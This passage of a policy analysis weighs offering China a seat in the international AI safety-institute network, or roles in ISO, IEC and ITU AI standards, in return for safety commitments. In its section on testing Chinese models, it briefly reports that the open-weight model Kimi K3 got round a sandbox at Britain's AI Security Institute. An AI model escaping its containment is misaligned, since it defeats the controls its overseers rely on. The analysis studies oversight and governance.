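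The commitment has to be demanding, such as a real limit on AI development, because a government will make an easy promise for almost any reward. WVIA reports that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its progress. A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair and as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. Both offers also have to be credible. Chinese contacts told Graylin that they doubted the United States would honour agreements, so Beijing might turn down chips it badly wanted because it expected Washington to cut off the supply later.

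The size of the offer also matters. Beijing might choose a seat over a thousand H200s but still choose unrestricted access to Blackwell chips over any number of seats, so an experiment of this kind could only rank the particular offers in it.

In the Busan truce, China temporarily gave up the use of its rare-earth controls, a real sacrifice of leverage, and received tariff relief. Showing that material benefits weigh more than seats would also require a case in which a government asked China for a similar sacrifice in return for a seat and Beijing refused.

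## The safety-institute network and the case for keeping China out

The members of the safety-institute network could offer to admit China. The case against doing so depends partly on what members share with each other. So far they have mostly shared methods for testing AI, many of which are public.

### How the Network formed

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not say who the partners were or how another country could become one. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, is not binding. It lists steps that the signatories "may" take, such as exchanging tests and sharing information about models "as appropriate". As the summit began, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced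 her own plan for a global network of institutes and a meeting in the San Francisco area, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the agency in her department that houses the American institute.

That meeting took place on 20 and 21 November 2024. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, took part only through the EU, and Kenya joined without having signed. The Network then had ten members and was chaired by the United States. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the meeting calls them the "initial" members, which suggests that the hosts expected others to follow. No others had joined by the time the Network met in Seoul in 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed the same ten in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

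The Network's purpose narrowed after Donald Trump returned to office. In June 2025 his administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to evaluate both American and "adversary" AI systems, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. Six months later, the Network dropped the word "safety" from its name. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It does not mention American politics, although the new name suits Washington's preferences.

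In 2024 the network's members wanted a common understanding of the risks of AI and the ways to reduce them. Since December 2025 they have concentrated on measurement and evaluation, so a country that joined today would probably have little say over what developers should do about a dangerous system.

### What the members do together

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which they finished before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from the American company Meta, on general academic knowledge, ability in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations (false statements a model makes about material it has been given). The main purpose was to learn how institutes in different countries could run the same test, not to find out whether Llama was dangerous.

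NIST reports that small differences in testing method and the techniques used to optimize a model could both affect the results. This matters for any future agreement with China. If two governments agreed to hold back models that scored above a certain level on a test of hacking ability, each would need confidence that the other's laboratories would get the same score for the same model. Otherwise a model could pass in one country and fail in the other without anybody cheating.

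At the San Francisco meeting, the members also issued a joint statement on risk assessments, which they agreed should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. Governments and foundations promised more than US$11 million for research on AI-generated fakes, including US$7.2 million over four years from South Korea's institute.

The members' 2026 publications are more technical. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of agreement they published in February, after workshops in San Diego. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and say how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail elsewhere. The members did not agree on how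 much evaluators should disclose about dangerous abilities, or on how closely reports should follow a single template.

The members then issued their first best-practice guide at the Seoul meeting, held alongside a large machine-learning conference. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organizations that test models they did not build. It covers choosing tests, scoring, record-keeping and "elicitation", the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Elicitation matters because a model may fail a badly worded test and still have the ability the test was meant to find, and a more patient attacker might then find it first. The members plan further guidance, especially on AI agents.

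Chinese laboratories can read and follow the published guidance without belonging to the Network. Membership would also let them help write the next guide and take part in discussions that are left out of the published version.

### What membership does not give

Members of the Network do not get a binding vote. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published by the think tank IAPS, reports that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions when it first met. It describes the Network as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". In 2026 the members still presented their results as points of consensus. A Chinese delegate might be able to delay a text by objecting to it, but the other institutes could publish the same advice under their own names.

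Members also do not automatically get access to unreleased models, because companies grant it to individual governments. OpenAI, for example, gave the American and British institutes early access to its o1 model in 2024, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. Adan and colleagues advised the Network not to replace such arrangements with a common one. Detailed information about an advanced model could help others copy it, and companies may want to choose which governments receive it. Companies also have more reason to cooperate with their home government than with a network that has no power over them.

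Even Britain's institute, which coordinates the Network, cannot count on access to new American models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked the two companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Washington reversed the policy in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but said that countries relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

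A seat would therefore not give Chinese testers access to American models. This makes the seat less valuable to Beijing but removes one of the more alarming objections to offering it.

### Why China was absent at the start

There are two possible formal explanations for China's absence. China had no official national AI safety institute in November 2024, and although its representatives attended the Seoul summit, they did not sign the statement that led to the Network. Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, show that neither reason would have been enough to keep China out. Australia and Kenya had no institutes either, and Kenya had not signed in Seoul, but both received invitations to San Francisco while China did not.

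The Seoul statement and NIST's account of the first meeting do not mention China, so the hosts' reasons for leaving it out have to be inferred from other evidence. Most of that evidence points to reluctance in Washington. Adan and colleagues wrote at the time that existing members, particularly the United States, had raised concerns about how China might misuse AI. Some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

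Raimondo sounded more open. Two months before the San Francisco meeting, she told the Associated Press that there were "certain risks that we are aligned in wanting to avoid", and gave AI applied to nuclear weapons and bioterrorism as examples. She said her officials were still working out which other scientists might come. When the meeting opened, NIST announced that scientists from governments outside the Network would take part, but did not name the countries.

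China's government had its own reasons to hesitate. Elmgren and Guest describe new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai competing to become the national one. They also suggest that China's leaders would have found it awkward to copy a British and American invention, and embarrassing if they were then not invited to join the network. Still, some prominent Chinese scientists wanted China to join. In July 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, publicly argued for a Chinese institute that could take part in the network.

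In February 2025, China launched CnAISDA, which the Carnegie Endowment calls the country's "self-described counterpart" to the institutes abroad. After that, the lack of an institute no longer did much to explain China's absence from the Network. Members' announcements about their meetings in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul mention neither a Chinese request to join nor a refusal. This is weak evidence about what Beijing wants, because a government that expected to be turned away would probably ask privately first, and the Network had no application procedure that would have left a public record.

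### The argument for exclusion

The security argument starts from the fact that some tests are dangerous to share. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need difficult questions and an answer key, which may be useful to a person trying to make the weapon. Testers who try to get past a model's safeguards also end up with a list of methods that work.

Canada's institute, which argues for the greatest possible transparency, makes an exception for this material. AISI describes its position as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data on weapons and cyberattacks, and details of how they got round safeguards. Adan and colleagues add that an institute might also want to withhold elicitation techniques, since a technique that improves a model's performance in a test may also improve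 it in ordinary use. A rival's developers could then benefit from work meant to make AI safer.

Another argument is that governments speak more freely among allies. An institute that finds a model can break into a type of industrial control system may want to warn its allies before anybody else knows, but it might say nothing in a meeting that included a rival's officials. Companies might also become less willing to let an institute test their models if the results would be shared more widely. Adan and colleagues think that methods for testing national-security risks may be best kept to institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

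But that last point also applies to the current Network. Some of its ten members have closer security ties than others, so the most sensitive exchanges would probably take place in smaller groups even if China never joined. Admitting China would end some frank discussion among the ten, but perhaps not the most important discussions.

The political argument has the clearest official backing. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has a section titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It names the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and ITU among the bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks or development strategies, and says the United States supports "like-minded nations" working together on AI according to shared values. Besides the complaint about Chinese companies and surveillance standards, the White House objected to "burdensome regulations"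 and vague codes of conduct.

The US AI action plan recommends that the United States use its position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Tech Policy Press' *The US aims to win the AI race*, which quotes this passage, suggests that the administration minds the regulations more than the Chinese influence. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, however, welcomed the aim of countering China in these bodies.

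The section does not name the Network, but American officials have since applied the policy to it. In February 2026 they gave the same aims for CAISI's participation, in almost the same words, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Countering authoritarian influence is one of Washington's stated reasons for taking part, and giving China a say in the Network's methods would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

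A Chinese seat could also lend the Network's authority to positions that other members reject. The Action Plan tells CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish evaluations where appropriate, according to the text reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Chinese technical document that Zhu cites instead treats answers that violate "core socialist values" as a security risk. If both governments helped write guidance on testing what models say, they would have to leave out political censorship or find wording that each could read in its own way. Beijing could then cite the guidance as evidence that its tests follow international practice.

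This is a good reason to exclude China from guidance on political content, but a much weaker reason to exclude it from work on biological weapons or hacking, where the two governments do not disagree in this way about what counts as harm.

Washington has also considered pressing other countries to take sides. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, described a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June 2026. The draft warned that they could not belong to both Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with it. It did not name China or address the safety-institute network, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it. But Japan, Australia and South Korea belong to both Pax Silica and the Network, so they would have reason to avoid sponsoring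 a Chinese seat if Washington opposed it.

American policy leaves some room for shared work on safety. The administration has agreed to discuss testing directly with Beijing, and The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* interpreted October's decision on British access as a softer position on international AI safety. The administration may object less to talking with China about tests than to making China a joint author of the results.

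### The replies

Supporters of inclusion can reply that guidance on dangerous AI is of limited use if it does not reach the countries that build such AI. Adan and colleagues name China as the most notable country close to the frontier but outside the Network. A cyberattack or engineered disease involving a non-member's model could still harm member states.

China is also writing its own rules on some of the same risks. In May 2026 three Chinese government agencies identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree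 on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritize them.

The Network is preparing its own guidance on agents. If the two groups work separately, their tests may give different results for the same system, a problem the institutes encountered with Llama. Working together early would be easier than reconciling two finished methods, especially after Chinese developers had built their procedures around a mandatory standard. But this would not necessarily require a Chinese seat. The two sides could exchange drafts, or Chinese experts could attend selected workshops.

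Supporters of including China can answer the security argument by separating low-risk topics from sensitive ones. Adan and colleagues list several topics that carry very little risk: how a country set up its institute, which models evaluators should test and for what, the software that runs the tests, and what counts as an AI incident. The organizers of the Bletchley Park summit similarly invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. The members could offer China an associate or observer place limited to the low-risk topics.

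A limited seat is a sensible answer, but it would exclude China from some of the work where its help would be most valuable. Raimondo thought every country should want to prevent AI from being applied to nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, and tests for those risks contain some of the most sensitive material. The topics that members could safely open to China are closer to those they already publish on. Members would therefore give up little by offering a limited seat, while Beijing would get recognition and an earlier view of the guidance, but not much else.

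In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes' work to the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers from different regions. This could widen the range of views without changing the network's membership, and could bring Chinese views into decisions about what to measure. It would probably not appeal to an American administration that complains about UN work on AI governance, and it would not give Beijing recognition as a member of the network.

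### Testing Chinese models without China

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test these "open-weight" models without the developer's help or permission. Foreign governments can therefore examine these models while China remains outside the Network.

Britain has tested a Chinese model. In August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited in The Standard. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to stop a model from reaching anything outside it. On 1 September a senior official at China's internet regulator warned about the same kind of failure, calling for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes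 and attack real systems. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the test.

Open weights reduce what the members would gain from admitting China, because members can already test many Chinese models themselves. They still cannot test a Chinese model before release, learn how its developer trained it, or make the developer fix a fault. Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models because the developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, so a later test may reveal a dangerous ability too late to contain it. Members that want to prevent such releases need a Chinese commitment to test earlier, and admitting China would not produce that commitment unless they made it a condition.

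Foreign testing makes a say over testing methods more valuable to Beijing. British and American evaluators already judge Chinese products by methods that China had no part in choosing, and a poor result could put off foreign customers. As a member, China could argue for different methods, or at least see them before the results appeared. Chinese evaluators cannot examine the leading American models in the same way, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their weights, and a seat would not change that.

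The imbalance may also shrink if Beijing restricts overseas access to some of China's leading models, which it was considering, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Foreign institutes could then no longer rely on downloading the most capable Chinese systems, so cooperation with China would become more valuable to the Network's members. Beijing could also offer access to those systems in return for a seat.

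## What China already holds in ISO, IEC and ITU

China is already a full member of ISO, IEC and ITU, so other governments can offer it only what it still lacks there. How much that is depends on which steps in writing a standard give experts influence, and on how far Chinese experts have got at each step.

### From proposal to published standard

An ISO or IEC standard usually begins as a proposal from a national body, such as the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). The proposal gives a title and scope, and often includes a first draft. Work starts once a majority of member countries approve it, according to BIS, India's national standards body. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also promise to supply experts. If the scope of a proposal on AI risks covers false answers and leaked data but omits loss of human control, anyone who wants to add that subject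 after the vote has to reopen the scope.

A working group then drafts the text. National bodies register experts to the group, and a large country can send many. A convenor runs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus, which in ISO means that no important party keeps opposing the text. A project editor maintains the text, collects comments and proposes a response to each one. This gives editors a lot of quiet influence, because most experts do standards work alongside another job and will often accept the wording they are given.

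Later drafts go to all the member countries. In each country, a national mirror committee studies the draft and decides the country's comments and vote. A draft international standard passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. China has only one vote, even if a hundred of its experts work on the wording.

SC 42 also publishes two lesser kinds of document: technical specifications, for subjects not yet ready for a full standard, and technical reports, which give information without setting requirements. Counts of "international standards" in announcements often include all three.

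In ITU-T, companies take part alongside the member states. Each study group divides its work into "Questions", led by rapporteurs. Members send in "contributions", which range from new proposals to small corrections. Once a study group accepts a project as a "work item", editors draft it and other members can sign up as supporters. The study group normally approves the finished text, called a Recommendation, by consensus and without a vote.

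Once ITU-T opens a work item, it is very likely to approve it. Of 2,766 work items between 2017 and 2022, ITU-T refused to approve only two, according to Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), which NIST commissioned on the instructions of Congress. (Exovera belongs to an American defence contractor, but it is often sceptical of alarm about China.) The most important decision is therefore whether to open a work item.

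Opponents can stop a proposal when a study group decides whether to accept it as a work item. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei proposed "New IP", a plan to redesign some of the internet's basic technology. An executive at Huawei's American subsidiary chaired the ITU-T group that promoted it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the existing protocols, and the main American telecoms industry association objected. In December 2020 the responsible study group refused to accept any work items on New IP and banned discussion of it through March 2022. Even with the chair and many supporters, Huawei could not win over members who thought the plan would divide the internet.

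### China's place in the AI subcommittee

China hosted SC 42's first plenary in Beijing in April 2018 but held neither of the committee's two top posts. JTC 1 had already named an American as chair, and ANSI had supplied the committee manager.

China has instead built up its numbers below that level. The industry ministry's China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the mirror committee. By July 2025 the committee had 602 company members and had registered 106 experts with SC 42, 23 of them recruited the year before, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

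In November 2024 the convenors of SC 42's five regular working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. The Chinese convenor led Working Group 5, on computational methods. A year later a Chinese convenor also led Working Group 2, on data, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). An American had held that post in 2024, so China appears to have gained it while the US government was promising to counter Chinese influence in such bodies.

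Working Groups 1 and 3 matter more for a bargain about safety. Working Group 1 developed the standard on how organizations should manage AI, and Working Group 3 deals with robustness and functional safety. Their convenors in 2024 were a Canadian and an Irish expert.

The editors in SC 42 come from a wider range of countries than its top officers. In October 2020 the subcommittee reappointed editors for 11 projects. Four had a British editor, France and Germany had two each, and China, India and Japan had one each. None of the editors was American, although Americans held the posts of chair and committee manager.

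By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five more, including a revision of one of the six, according to SESEC. The table combines SESEC's list with dates from the subcommittee's plenaries and Exovera.

| Document | Subject | Kind | Start | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24372 | Computational approaches | Technical report | May 2019, project approved | 2021 |
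| TS 4213 | Measuring how well AI classifies | Technical specification | October 2019, vote agreed | 2022 |
| 5259-4 | Data quality | Full standard | April 2020, vote agreed | 2024 |
| 5392 | Knowledge engineering | Full standard | April 2020, vote agreed | 2024 |
| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI | Technical specification | Spring 2021, vote agreed | 2024 |
| TR 17903 | Machine-learning hardware | Technical report | April 2022, project approved | 2024 |

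Only two of the six are full standards. Most took two to four years to publish, so China would not get a published text from a new editorship for some time.

TS 8200 is the most relevant to safety because it concerns whether people can control an automated AI system. Chinese experts led its development through the ordinary procedure, without any bargain between governments. Offering Beijing a leading role in international work on AI control would therefore give it something it has already had without making concessions.

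### One document, step by step

The Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek led the proposal for technical report TR 24372, an overview of the main computational approaches in AI. ISO and IEC approved the project in May 2019, according to Exovera, which drew on Chinese sources.

Working Group 5 was responsible for the subject and first met in person in Tokyo that October. China had helped prepare for the group's creation. Tangli Liu, an engineer SAC had put forward, convened one of SC 42's early study groups and then Working Group 5.

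Also in October 2019, the US government added iFlytek to its Entity List over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods or technology to the foreign organizations on the list. The project continued, and SC 42 reappointed Wanzhong Ma of China as its editor in October 2020. ISO and IEC published the report in December 2021, 31 months after approving the project. It was reportedly the first ISO and IEC technical report on AI that China had led.

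TR 24372 is a technical report, so nobody has to comply with it, and a buyer could hardly cite it in a contract. It may still have influenced later work. Exovera argues that China has gained most from documents of this kind, such as overviews, vocabularies and reference architectures (general plans of how a system's parts fit together), because other committees build on their terms and categories. This influence is hard to measure, since nobody can tell how a later standard would have read if someone else had written the overview.

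### What China gained in Chengdu

China also holds leadership posts in JTC 1, the parent committee. At the November 2025 plenary in Chengdu, it persuaded the committee to set up a group on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain), with a Chinese convenor. Chinese experts kept the leadership of the working group on smart cities and of a group that coordinates work on drones, and they won approval to revise a smart-city standard. According to SESEC, they also led two technology reports that the committee decided to publish.

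SESEC took this list from a Chinese account on the messaging service WeChat. The account presented the results as accomplishments, so it probably left out any proposals that failed. Still, the results show that China can win new posts at a meeting attended by American, Japanese and European delegates. None of the results concerned the testing of advanced AI models.

A Chinese chair can still face pressure from other countries over a committee's basic purpose. Yu Yuntao, the Chinese chair of the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, had to answer questions from Japan, the United States and Britain about what it should cover. The subcommittee has set up a group to clarify its scope.

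### The claim of 78 standards

At a press conference on 24 November 2026, China's market regulator made the much larger claim that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards (闫, 2026, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*). Of these, 29 are foundational standards that apply across industries, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

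The number is hard to reconcile with SC 42's catalogue, which lists 45 published standards, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. China could not have led 78 published standards in a committee that had published 45 in total. The six documents that Chinese experts had led by the end of 2025 would be about 13% of that catalogue. (ISO's own page for SC 42 gives a figure of 59, but that counts standards that contribute to the UN's development goals.)

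The regulator's number covers more committees and more stages of work. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026) refers to ISO and IEC as a whole and describes 15 Chinese technical bodies working on the sectoral standards. It describes China's role with the verb *yánzhì* (研制), which means "develop". It makes an even weaker claim about the 49 sectoral standards, saying that China "took the lead in promoting" their development.

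Judging by the regulator's own examples, the 78 seem to include work at almost any stage. A standard on AI in city management, with experts from 16 countries, had only just become an approved project. The first part of a series on predicting industrial machine failures had already been published, according to IT之家's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式 AI 治理国际标准提案*.

IT之家 also reports that China had nearly 400 registered experts across AI work in ISO and IEC, but only 155 registrations in SC 42. One person can register for more than one group, so those registrations represent at most 155 people, and most of the 400 must work elsewhere. Some are probably in the subcommittee on user interfaces, since the regulator listed human-computer interaction among its subjects. Exovera found a Chinese institute leading a project in that subcommittee on how computers label human emotions.

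The meaning of "led" is also unclear. A country might claim to have led a standard because it proposed it, supplied the editor, or shared the editing with others. Exovera shows that SAC's reporting forms have separate boxes for standards that Chinese experts "led" and those they "participated in", so officials distinguish between the two. But ISO does not publish the nationality of a standard's authors, and outsiders cannot check the total.

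Officials have an incentive to count generously. The same forms include the number of chairs, secretaries, registered experts and votes cast. In 2024 China set a national target of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. The claim of 78 may well be true by the regulator's definition, and it is useful evidence of how much effort China puts into the work, but other governments can learn little from it about how many of their companies will follow a text that China led.

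### Proposals, acceptance and use

Exovera made the most detailed attempt to measure China's influence. For ITU, it recovered old membership lists from an internet archive and counted contributions and work items by country. For ISO, which publishes far less, it counted positions held.

ITU had 16 Chinese members in December 2012, counting companies, universities and the government, and 106 in July 2022. American membership rose from 114 to 118 over the same period. Chinese members made 29% of contributions to ITU-T's study groups in 2012 and 53% in 2021, while the American share stayed near 10%.

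The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how likely a new work item was to have a Chinese supporter. The estimated likelihood rose from 60% in January 2017 to 78% in January 2022. These estimates exclude the 64% of work items that had no named supporter. China supported 23% of all work items.

The gains in ISO were smaller. Between 2012 and mid-2022, China's committee secretariats rose from 51 to 76, while those of the United States fell from 119 to 92. The number of Chinese convenors tripled between 2012 and 2021, from 75 to 226, but the United States still had 421.

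Exovera attributes the difference between the two bodies to how much competition there is for each kind of role. Anybody can send ITU-T another contribution or sign up to support a work item, and China does both in great numbers. It had a rapporteur or associate rapporteur on 56 of the 81 Questions in the 2017–2021 period. For posts that countries had to compete for, China did about as well as other active members. It held only two of the 11 study group chairs in that period, the same as Japan and South Korea, and one in the next.

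The number of contributions a country sends can be a misleading measure of its influence, as a contest over 5G networks shows. On one Question, China sent 374 contributions and the United States sent 134, so China took up more of the meeting's time. But Americans edited 31 of the 70 work items, while Chinese experts edited 14.

Subsidies of the kind Clingendael described may help explain the volume. In 2022 one Beijing district offered up to 30,000 yuan (a little over US$4,000) to organizations that helped write an international standard. According to Exovera, government offices have sometimes encouraged participants to split one submission into several. Some observers thought that a trusted voice on a committee mattered more than votes or written contributions, but governments cannot easily grant that trust as part of a bargain.

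Even a good standard that every member approves may go unused. Neither ISO nor ITU publishes systematic figures on who uses its standards, and Exovera recommended that the United States make extra funding conditional on such data. Without usage data, nobody can say whether the Chinese-led documents in SC 42 have changed what companies do.

China's own use of SC 42's work is a partial test, and the record is limited. By July 2025, according to SESEC, China's mirror committee had adopted two key SC 42 standards, on terminology and AI management, as Chinese standards. It also planned to turn more Chinese standards into international ones. A Chinese standard on AI risk management from October 2025 draws on the ISO and IEC guidance but uses its own method for grading risks.

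The clearest case is a specification on the risks of generative AI, which China leads in SC 42. China's market regulator presented it in November 2026 as the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. Experts from Alibaba Cloud contributed to the international text and used its framework for a Chinese standard on the same subject. But one of them told a meeting in December 2025 that the international technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China, and that the Chinese version would need substantial changes. SESEC reports that many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish their version first.

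China was thus leading an international text that it did not expect to adopt at home, perhaps because Chinese law imposes content rules that other countries would not accept. If a government gave China the lead on a safety standard, Chinese companies might still not follow it. The government would have to ask China to commit separately to adopting the standard at home.

By December 2025, the mirror committee's plans for China's domestic AI standards covered 344 documents, against 11 in SC 42. They include nine guidance documents on AI agents, covering subjects such as an identity code and rules for how agents find and communicate with each other. Yang Lei of CESI told the December meeting that China had relied on foreign methods for testing AI and was moving towards a system in which chips, models and tests would all be Chinese. If that happens, influence over foreign test methods may matter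 less to companies that sell mainly in China, though exporters would still want it.

### Posts and AI work in ITU

According to Exovera, industry groups and think tanks most often see Chinese state influence in ITU-T. Most specialists thought the rules of ISO and IEC were strong enough to prevent any one country from dominating them. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, ran ITU as a whole from 2015 to 2022.

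No Chinese official now holds any of ITU's five top elected posts. Member states fill these posts every four years at the plenipotentiary conference. In Doha in November 2026, they elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States to a second term as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes (Business News This Week, *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General*, 2026). Seizo Onoe of Japan remained director of the standardization bureau, the post most relevant to AI rules.

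China won one of the 13 Asian and Australasian seats on the 48-member Council, which governs ITU between conferences. Jianjun Cheng of China also joined the board that interprets the rules on radio frequencies, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The United States won a seat on each body too. Until 2030, governments could not fulfil a promise to support a Chinese candidate for one of the top five posts, so it would be a poor reward for a safety commitment they want soon.

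The conference's 179 participating states also agreed on ITU's priorities for AI, which are to promote secure and compatible AI technologies, to support international AI standards that make communications networks more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). These priorities fit ITU's earlier work, which included groups on AI in farming and on AI's environmental effects. They give ITU no obvious mandate to decide how developers should test advanced models before release, though countries could use the word "secure" to raise some safety questions. If China wanted ITU to have that mandate, other members would have to agree to broaden the priorities, and the United States opposes international regulation of AI.

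### What other governments can still give or refuse

The chair of SC 42 is the most valuable post that China lacks in AI standards. Wael Diab's term runs until the end of 2027. ANSI would normally nominate his successor, because it holds the secretariat, and JTC 1 would have to approve the choice. Washington could ask ANSI to nominate a Chinese engineer or to share the leadership, but ANSI and its member companies might refuse. The post of convenor of the working group on trustworthiness would be a smaller offer and closer to the subject of a safety deal.

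Support for Chinese proposals would be easier to give but less valuable to China, which already finds enough partners to start projects. Its smart-city work, for example, involves 16 countries. China has more use for help at the later stages, when a minority of national bodies can block a draft. But those bodies are supposed to judge drafts on technical merit, and a government that promised their votes in advance would undermine the process that gives the standard its value.

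A host government controls visas, so it can admit or refuse a Chinese delegate without asking any standards body. Exovera wanted Washington to pay for more standards meetings in the United States. However, SC 42 held all its plenaries online from April 2020 to late 2022 and allowed remote participation at its Berlin meeting in 2023. An expert without a visa might miss important informal conversations, but China would still have its vote.

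If an American engineer doing standards work explains a design to a colleague from a company on the Entity List, American export rules may treat the explanation as an export that needs a licence. Exovera warned in August 2022 that unclear rules could accidentally discourage American companies from taking part in standards work. The Commerce Department had made an exception for standards work with Huawei in 2020, and in September 2022 it extended an exception to other listed organizations, covering less sensitive technology.

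Washington could narrow this exception as a threat or widen it as a reward. But the rules bind American engineers, not the committee, so if the exception were narrowed, listed Chinese companies would keep their places through SAC while their American competitors might have to stop taking part. iFlytek's listing did not stop a Chinese editor from finishing TR 24372. A company would gain much more from being removed from the list than from a wider exception, because it could then buy American technology as well as discuss it in committee.

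China has no vote in the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the standards the EU formally recognizes are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law, so those standards may have more practical force in Europe than anything SC 42 publishes on its own.

China has contacts with foreign standards bodies and companies. The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the European standards bodies pay for SESEC, whose staff attend meetings of the Chinese mirror committee. Siemens was the only foreign company to help write the first two parts of a Chinese standard on large language models. Experts from SESEC, ITU-T and Nokia's Shanghai company contributed to *全球人工智能标准发展报告*, a 2025 report on global AI standards from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The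 mirror committee planned to strengthen its ties with CEN, CENELEC and ANSI in 2026.

European governments could offer more of this, such as regular briefings on JTC 21's drafts, or ask for Chinese experts to be allowed to observe its meetings. Giving China a vote would be much harder, because CEN and CENELEC are associations of European national bodies. China also has an indirect route into European standards that needs no concession. The Vienna Agreement lets ISO and CEN develop standards jointly, and since 2022 SC 42 has had a group looking at which projects to share with JTC 21. When JTC 21 adopts a text from SC 42, that text includes the work of any Chinese experts who helped write it.

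## What CnAISDA shows about the pull of a seat

No government has publicly offered China a place in the safety-institute network in return for anything. But China set up CnAISDA to deal with the network's members after Britain invited China to one international meeting on AI safety and the United States left it off the list of members at another. If the hope of a seat changes what China does, CnAISDA is the most likely example.

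### From Bletchley to Paris

Chinese concern about losing control of AI began before the summits. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace it to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. In 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms calling for AI to stay under human control at all times. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American non-profit that wants governments to coordinate on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the remark in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

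Britain invited China to Bletchley Park that November despite considerable controversy at home and abroad. The hosts wanted to discuss the most serious risks from the most advanced AI and thought China had to be there. Singer and colleagues find that the launch there of the British and American institutes made leading Chinese experts increasingly keen to set up one of their own.

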